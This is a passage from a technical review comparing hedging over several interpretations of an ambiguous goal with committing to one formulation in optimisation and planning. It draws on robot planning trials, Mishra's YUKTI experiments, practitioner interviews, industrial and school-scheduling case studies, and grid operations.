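*Masked IRL* (2025) tries to remove the ambiguity rather than hedge over it, using a demonstration to rewrite an unclear instruction as a clear one. It produced an average of 1.12 rewrites per instruction, and these included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time. Hedging would add little here because there is usually only one candidate.

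### The same evidence, with and without hedging

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compared hedging over several specifications with committing to one, using the same evidence. A robot had to set a table with eight objects, stacking three of them in a particular order. An earlier method had inferred 25 possible specifications in linear temporal logic from 30 demonstrations and given each a probability. The true specification was the fourth most likely.

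*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a follow-up, illustrates the method with a plate, a bowl and a fork. Two candidate specifications have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and one is stricter about the order. Placing the plate and then the bowl, and leaving out the fork, satisfies both. The rule maximises the probability-weighted satisfaction of the candidates, so it is an expected-value rule, although Shah and colleagues call it "minimum regret".

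| Specifications the planner used | Successful runs out of 20,000 | Different orders used | States in the compiled specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest one | 9,920 | 10,215 | 193 |
| The three likeliest | 19,987 | 4,882 | 353 |
| The four likeliest | 19,995 | 4,253 | 449 |
| All 25 | 19,997 | 1,962 | 3,025 |

The most likely specification left out one of the ordering rules, and a plan that committed to it failed about half the time. On a real robot arm, the committed plan succeeded in 12 of 20 runs and the fully hedged plan in all 20.

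The hedge over three specifications succeeded almost every time even though the true specification was not among them, presumably because the three together contained all the necessary ordering rules. A candidate set can therefore protect the user without containing the intended interpretation, as long as a plan that satisfies the candidates also satisfies the user. This is more likely with constraints, which a cautious plan can combine, than with conflicting objectives.

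The trial isolates the effect of hedging, but its conditions favoured hedging. The researchers chose the set of 30 demonstrations because it left the most uncertainty, although 71 were available. They did not test whether a few more demonstrations, or a person watching one failed run, would have corrected the most likely specification.

Hedging mainly made the robot less flexible and increased the computation it needed. There are 6,720 valid orders for the eight objects, and the full hedge used fewer than 30 per cent of them in 20,000 runs. (The committed planner's total is higher than 6,720 because it includes invalid orders.) Losing most of the valid orders did no harm in this trial because they were all equally good. In a factory, where some orders cost less than others, hedging could be expensive even when the first interpretation was right.

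### Hedging over invented numbers

Mishra's proposed system, YUKTI, labels each number in a formulation as given, assumed or taken from a benchmark. It attaches a probability distribution to the uncertain ones, such as the figure a language model invents for "oncologists respond well to clinical content". A guess θ might become θe^ξ, where ξ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If ξ has a standard deviation of 0.2, about two thirds of draws lie between 0.82 and 1.22 times the original guess.

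The system first finds a pool of plans using the original guesses. It then redraws the numbers K times and rates every plan again. A plan is undominated if no other feasible plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The robustness score is

ρ(x) = (number of draws in which plan x is feasible and undominated) / K.

YUKTI discards the plans that score below the median, then picks the remaining plan closest to an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective. It can also allow for a wrong equation by replacing part of the formulation in a draw, with probability ε, with an alternative, such as one in which two measures work less well together than separately.

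A high robustness score is weaker evidence than it seems. Doing nothing is usually the cheapest plan, so when cost is one of the objectives, no other plan can dominate it, and it can score 1 even if it achieves nothing. Mishra proves that a plan's expected regret equals 1 − ρ times its average regret in cases where it is not the best plan, but ρ in that theorem is the probability that the plan is the best in the pool, not its robustness score. The two must differ in Mishra's cancer-screening example, because all 135 plans have robustness scores of at least 0.56 and they cannot all have more than a 50% chance of being the best.

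Mishra tests the choice of plan in a simulation of cancer screening. Published trials give the separate effects of mailing test kits, sending text reminders and helping patients through the process. The optimiser's formulation adds these effects, but in the simulation the measures interfere with each other, so combining them brings much less benefit than the sum. The table gives the regret over 800 simulated outcomes, in Mishra's units of value.

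| Plan | Use of the three measures | Average regret | Average regret in the worst 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for a single objective | All three in full | 1.091 | 1.471 |
| Compromise between objectives, no hedging | One in full, one at 88 per cent | 0.407 | 0.627 |
| Hedged plan | One in full | 0.021 | 0.114 |

The hedged plan cuts average regret by 98 per cent and regret in the worst cases by 92 per cent compared with the first plan. But nearly two thirds of the reduction in average regret appears in the second row, before any hedging.

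Mishra's second test uses real records of 41,188 telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank. For each of 25 customer groups, defined by job and age, a rule chooses whether to call mobiles or landlines and how often to call. The point rule picks the option with the highest success rate in the training data. The hedged rule picks the option with the highest average over the lowest quarter of its range of plausible success rates.

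On records that neither rule had seen, the bank's own choices had a success rate of 11.4 per cent, the point rule 14.6 per cent and the hedged rule 15.2 per cent. Hedging added six successes per thousand calls over the point rule, a relative gain of about 4 per cent. More than four fifths of the hedged rule's improvement over the bank's choices came from using the data, which the point rule also did.

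### Why the two gains differ so much

The simulation's headline percentage is a cut in regret, while the bank test's is a rise in the success rate, so the two are not directly comparable. In the bank test, the best choices in hindsight would have succeeded 17.4 per cent of the time. The point rule fell short of that by 2.8 percentage points and the hedged rule by 2.2, so hedging cut the shortfall by about 21 per cent, still far below the simulation's 98 per cent.

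Most of the remaining difference comes from the kind of error the single formulation makes. In the simulation, it leaves out the interference between measures, so it makes the same serious mistake every time. The hedge was set to give a probability of one half to formulations with diminishing returns, which the true world also has. This setting gave it information about the kind of mistake to expect, though not the exact equation. A person who suspected diminishing returns could have added an interaction to the single formulation, but the test did not include a version that does this.

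The bank records contained no such hint. Both rules used the same data, and the hedged rule accounted only for uncertainty from random variation in the success rates. An option with three successes in ten calls may look better than one with 280 in a thousand, but its rate is much less certain. The hedged rule penalises options with less certain rates. A standard statistical correction that pulls small-sample rates towards the overall average might have produced much of the same gain while still using a single estimate, but Mishra did not test such a correction.

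The hedged rule also did worse than the bank's own choices when Mishra fitted the rules to earlier calls and tested them on later ones. Its success rate was 21.4 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent for the bank. The general success rate had roughly tripled between the two periods, and a distribution fitted to the earlier calls did not allow for that.

Neither test included rival goals. The bank wanted more successful calls under every candidate, and the health service wanted the benefits of screening. YUKTI keeps several objectives, such as reach and cost, but the user has stated them and wants to balance them. The gearbox plant's uncertain order is a different problem because the manager means only one of the two readings. In principle, YUKTI could draw a different objective or constraint each time, but Mishra does not test this. The tests also do not measure how well a language model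 produces the distributions.

### When the single plan obeys the rules

A third test by Mishra comes closer to comparing hedging with a well-checked formulation. It simulates how a drug company divides its effort among sales visits, emails and two kinds of written material. The company may email only doctors who have agreed to it, and must stay within limits on email frequency and approved content. Only 312 of the 1,296 possible plans meet all these rules.

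The plan that ignored these limits was unusable. Once the formulation included the limits, the ordinary point plan raised new prescriptions by 15 per cent over existing practice, compared with 12 per cent for the hedged plan. Hedging did not reduce the risk of a bad result either. At the fifth percentile of outcomes, the point plan gained €1.7 million and the hedged plan lost €0.3 million. Mishra's claim that the hedged plan protects against losses where the naive plan does not therefore fails for the point plan that obeys the limits.

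This is one simulated case, and the point plan's simple model may have happened to suit it. Still, it gives a rare measure of how much worse hedging can do when the single formulation works well, in this case three percentage points of extra prescriptions. The missing limits were also a translation problem, and adding them to the formulation solved it.

### A comparison with equal budgets

No published trial appears to have compared hedging with improved extraction on the same budget. The closest are two user studies by Ratner and colleagues, which measured how much time people spent and the quality of the result.

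In the first, 30 people adjusted sliders to make a simulated robot follow a given route on each of five maps. They did this once with a single objective for all the maps and once with a separate objective for each map. The system then combined the separate objectives. The researchers measured regret on 100 new maps. Treating the single objective as evidence, as in inverse reward design, lowered its regret. Setting separate objectives lowered regret further and took less time.

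Separate objectives also did better in the second study, which used 60 people and a simulated robot arm. Across the two studies, separate objectives took 51 per cent less time on average and led to 70 per cent less regret than the single objective. Changing how people state a goal can therefore help more than drawing better inferences from a goal they have already stated. But participants took as long as they liked, so the time budgets were not equal. They also saw the correct route in advance, which a real designer would not. And every method used one objective for planning, so the studies compare ways of obtaining a goal rather than comparing hedged plans with committed ones.

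A direct comparison would start with real requests, including ambiguous ones at their usual frequency. Before any system sees a request, its owner and an expert would write down the intended formulation and seal it. Some owners discover what they want only when they see a plan, as the simulated school stakeholders did. Owners should therefore be able to revise the formulation after seeing every system's plan, without knowing which system made each plan.

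Each system would use the same language model and solver. The budget would cover computing and people's time, perhaps 15 dollars per request, which buys ten minutes of review at 90 dollars an hour. The trial would compare five ways of using it:

- Commit to the first formulation and leave most of the budget unspent.
- Spend the budget on questions, checks and review of one formulation.
- Spend it on finding and weighting candidates, then hedge over them.
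- Use those same candidates and weights, but commit to the likeliest.
- Divide the budget between improving the candidates and hedging over them.

Only the fourth option is missing from the CLIPS trial. Without it, a hedging system could win just because it had collected better evidence.

The main result would be each plan's regret under the sealed formulation. The trial should also report how much hedging loses, on average, when the first formulation is right and how much it saves when the first formulation is wrong. If these amounts are c and s, and e is the share of first formulations that are wrong, then

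average gain from hedging over committing = es − (1 − e)c.

In the earlier example with plans a, b and h, where c is 15 and s is 170, hedging would lose about 6 points on average if only 5 per cent of first formulations were wrong. A company could put its own error rate into the formula if a trial reported both c and s, but none has so far.

The trial would have to be fairly large. In the same example, hedging and the check that catches 56 per cent of errors differ by only 0.4 points on average, but on individual requests the checked plan ranges from 30 points better to 170 points worse. Estimating the average difference to within five points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 430 requests.

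## What practitioners want from an optimisation system

A hedging method could win such a trial and still go unused, because many people believe that decision-makers want one answer. The direct evidence for this belief is mostly anecdotal. In a VoxEU column, Manski retells how an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson supposedly replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number". Manski had often heard that policymakers could not cope with uncertainty, but knew of no systematic research on the question. In three studies reported in *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic gave participants mock forecasts with probability ranges and found that they were sensitive to the ambiguity. People can evidently take in a range, though they may still dislike it or use it badly.

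Someone who asks for "one answer" might want any of these:

- a single plan, because the plant can only run one
- a single stated objective, which somebody chose and can defend
- a plan that somebody can explain to the people who carry it out.

| What the system delivers | Single plan? | Single stated objective? | What someone has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for one formulation | Yes | Yes | The objective and the limits that shaped the plan |
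| Several near-optimal plans for one formulation | No | Yes | The same, and how the plans differ |
| One hedged plan | Yes | No | The candidate interpretations, any weights and the rule that combines them |
| A portfolio of formulations | No | Not until someone picks one | What each formulation assumes |

Hedging suits a manager who only wants one plan, but a portfolio of models does not. Both are awkward for a manager who wants one stated objective.

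### Interviews with fifteen developers

*It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who build optimisation models in fields such as logistics, healthcare and defence. Six were PhD students, though everyone had completed at least one real project. The interviews lasted 44 minutes on average, and each participant described one or two projects from start to finish.

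Clients' first descriptions were often vague or contradictory. Developers clarified them through meetings, documents and site visits, and several called this one of the longest parts of the project. One developer in transportation said that "99% of the time" the model lacked something the customer needed but mentioned only afterwards.

To validate a model, developers first applied common-sense "sniff tests" to its output. They then showed candidate plans to people who knew the work, as drawings for engineers or sample timetables for school administrators. Their critiques often revealed missing requirements, as happened with the simulated school stakeholders described earlier.

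Because of this habit, committing to one interpretation has an advantage that a trial of finished plans would miss. Suppose the gearbox plant's order for four housings is urgent. A manager who sees a plan for two will object at once, and the developer can correct the formulation. If the order can wait but the system hedges by making four, the manager sees nothing obviously wrong, and the plant may go on losing 120 dollars a shift.

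Developers who wanted to model uncertainty often lacked the probabilities that stochastic models need, so they simplified or asked experts to fill the gaps. They also settled for plans that were good enough, since a client might prefer a usable result in a day to a better one in a week.

Fifteen interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. Lawless and colleagues attribute the point about missing probabilities to two participants. Even in a random sample, two out of 15 would be consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent of all developers holding that view. This sample was not random, because six participants were recruited through personal connections.

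The study also excluded managers and end users, whose preferences matter most here. Its interview guide had no question about whether clients wanted one plan or several. It included a question about how developers had resolved any ambiguity, worded as if they had ended up with one formulation. The interviews therefore provide good evidence that clients want to discuss and criticise plans, but almost no evidence about whether they would accept a hedged plan.

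### A manufacturer that rejected the single best plan

DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes introducing optimisation at a large, unnamed manufacturer where dozens of planners coordinated production through spreadsheets. The first prototype took a few weeks to build and solved in a minute or two, but getting planners to use the system was much harder.

Some of the planners' requirements contradicted each other. One needed at least 600 units of a product, another said no product could exceed 40 per cent of the plant's output, and a third put the plant's capacity at 1,000 units. The solver found no feasible plan and identified these three constraints as conflicting. The planner who had asked for 600 units then conceded that some customer commitments might move to the following month.

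For constraints that planners insisted on keeping, the team allowed a violation of size s at a penalty of p × s, with p set higher for constraints that mattered more. The results showed what each constraint cost. One procurement manager discovered that an old minimum-purchase constraint was losing the company hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon.

Planners hesitated over the solver's first optimal plan because it included an awkward changeover between products, relied on a volatile supplier and broke promises to a sales director. The team then offered several plans with profits within a few per cent of the best. Planners could see, for example, that the third-best plan gave up 0.3 per cent of the margin but avoided the changeover.

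A single objective was not enough for them either. Maximising profit alone made production swing wildly from month to month, so the team ranked two goals. If P is the highest achievable profit and ε is the share of it that planners will give up, the second step is to

minimise monthly swings in production, subject to profit ≥ (1 − ε)P.

These planners wanted their goals stated and ranked, but not necessarily reduced to one. Having several objectives is common. Gurobi (2025), which sells a solver, surveyed 440 commercial users of optimisation and found that 39 per cent worked on problems with multiple objectives, according to a summary by Cresco International.

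DeJans reports more than 40,000 extra finished units a year and nearly 400 million dollars in additional profit over two years, and credits the system's adoption to tools that let planners understand how the model reached its results. This is the account of one author, who now works at Gurobi, and it has no comparison group. The company also made several changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much the choice of plans contributed. The system included a layer that tested candidate plans against uncertain demand and supply. DeJans calls this layer valuable but gives no results for it. Including uncertainty in the calculation did not prevent adoption, at least in this company.

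A choice of near-optimal plans offers less protection than a candidate set of interpretations. At the gearbox plant, only two whole-number plans come within 5 per cent of the best profit: two housings with six brackets, and one housing with seven brackets. Neither fills an urgent order for four housings. The plan that fills the order earns 15 per cent less, so a list of plans within 5 per cent of the best would leave it out.

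### Choosing from thousands of plans

San Francisco's school leaders could also compare thousands of near-optimal schedules when setting school start times, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the study by Delarue, Lian and Martin behind the press release, reports that the district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than 5 million dollars a year on transport. An earlier attempt to optimise start times in Boston had failed because stakeholders felt excluded, as Drossman and colleagues recount.

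In a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, most of the elementary school respondents approved of the changes. The leaders had wanted alternatives, but each family received one start time, so respondents were judging the schedule rather than the experience of choosing among thousands of possible schedules.

*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Longyearbyen, an Arctic town that has given up coal power. There, 126 residents designed an energy system by moving five sliders for investments such as wind, solar and heat storage. The researchers had computed 56,050 feasible designs, so the screen could update cost, emissions and other measures with each choice. Most participants said they had prioritised at least three of these measures.

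A user can state an objective clearly and still choose something quite different. The median design people chose cost 91 per cent more than the cheapest one, but when the researchers asked how much extra cost was acceptable, the median answer was 15 per cent. A system that treated 15 per cent as a limit would have excluded most of the designs people chose. The 91 per cent figure may not reflect their true preference either, because sessions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes and some residents may have expected the Norwegian government to pay.

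Comparing plans also takes effort. *Sample-Cluster-Select* (2025) points out that users offered several solutions may still be dissatisfied or slow to choose, because they may suspect that better ones exist. *ParetoChat* (2026) tested this kind of search with simulated decision-makers, who reviewed about six plans on average, compared with 9 to 25 under two older methods, but found the best plan less consistently. On one problem, an instruction to continue for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best plan from one to nine. Real managers may stop early, and for them a single hedged plan could be more useful than a long list.

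### How electricity grids deal with uncertainty

Grid operators decide which power stations to run before they know the next day's demand or wind. Stochastic optimisation makes this decision by planning over many possible scenarios. Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues write in *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) that academic studies have found it better than planning on a single forecast, but that most operators worldwide still use a single forecast.

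Practitioners have several reasons not to hedge that have little to do with wanting one answer. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) reports that, with realistic sets of scenarios, the problem can quickly become too large to solve in the time available. *Prescribed Robustness in Optimal Power Flow* (2023) cites the cost and risk of changing established procedures.

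Another reason is that the plan depends on which scenarios the computer samples. Dias Garcia and colleagues say that this makes the market less transparent and harder for participants to accept. *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization* (2025) argues that operators can more easily justify a robust method without sampling, because they can reproduce its result. A robust method still hedges, so the objection is to random sampling rather than hedging. But *Towards Improving Unit Commitment Economics* (2022) notes that such methods leave operators to decide every day how cautious to be. All these papers promote their own methods, and none of the reasons comes from a survey of operators.

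Candidate sets sampled from a language model have the same weakness. In the earlier example with plans a, b and h, suppose the model writes reading A nine times out of ten. If the system samples ten drafts and treats their shares as probabilities, all ten will take reading A in 35 per cent of runs, and the system will commit to plan a. In nearly all other runs it will choose h. Two runs on the same request would produce different plans about 45 per cent of the time. Saving the drafts would let an auditor reproduce the plan, but would not justify relying on that sample rather than another.

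Operators who plan on a single forecast still hedge. Dias Garcia and colleagues quote a 2019 report from California's grid operator that describes staff routinely raising the demand forecast and starting extra gas plants before the evening peak. The official model still produces one schedule from one forecast, but that forecast is no longer anyone's best estimate. Dias Garcia and colleagues criticise these adjustments as opaque.

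### Who answers for a compromise

Supporters of hedging can reply that a system can show users the single answer they prefer while still accounting for uncertainty in its calculations. That works for a manager who only wants a single plan, but it does not help one who has to defend the plan. At DeJans's manufacturer, the product planner had to explain any shortfall, even though the sales team had made the promises. If the system hedged without showing it, that planner would be defending a compromise between goals that nobody had stated, possibly with weights that came from a language model's temperature setting.

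A single formulation does not guarantee accountability either. DeJans watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes honouring a purchase minimum that had expired two quarters earlier. People also approve faulty specifications, as they did in the experiments on human review. But someone can at least question a written constraint, work out how much it worsens the result, and remove it.

Some hedges can meet the same standard. Suppose the gearbox order is urgent with probability q, and each missing housing would then cost the plant L dollars. If s is the number of housings short of four, maximising expected value means maximising

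120x + 90y − qLs.

This has the same form as the priced constraints that DeJans's planners used, with a penalty of p = qL. The solver plans all four housings once the penalty exceeds 60 dollars per missing housing. If L is 200 dollars, that happens when q is above 0.3. The manager can decide directly whether avoiding a missing housing is worth more than 60 dollars, without relying on a language model's probability. The compromise then has a stated objective and someone responsible for it. The formula assumes that the damage grows in proportion to the shortfall, which may be wrong if one missing housing loses the customer.

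The system can also explain this plan. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) sorts practitioners' questions about optimisation models into five types, including "what if" and "why not". If the manager asks why the plant is not making six brackets, the system can reply that doing so would earn 120 dollars more but leave the order two housings short. Explaining a plan that averages 25 sampled objectives is much harder, because the extra brackets might be better under some objectives, worse under others and impossible under the rest.

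The objection about accountability is therefore strongest against hedges with many candidates, or with weights that nobody has approved. For a hedge over a few named readings, the system can show one plan, the readings it is unsure between, and the cost of hedging. A manager who sees that the plan gives up 120 dollars in case the order is urgent would naturally tell the system whether the order is urgent.
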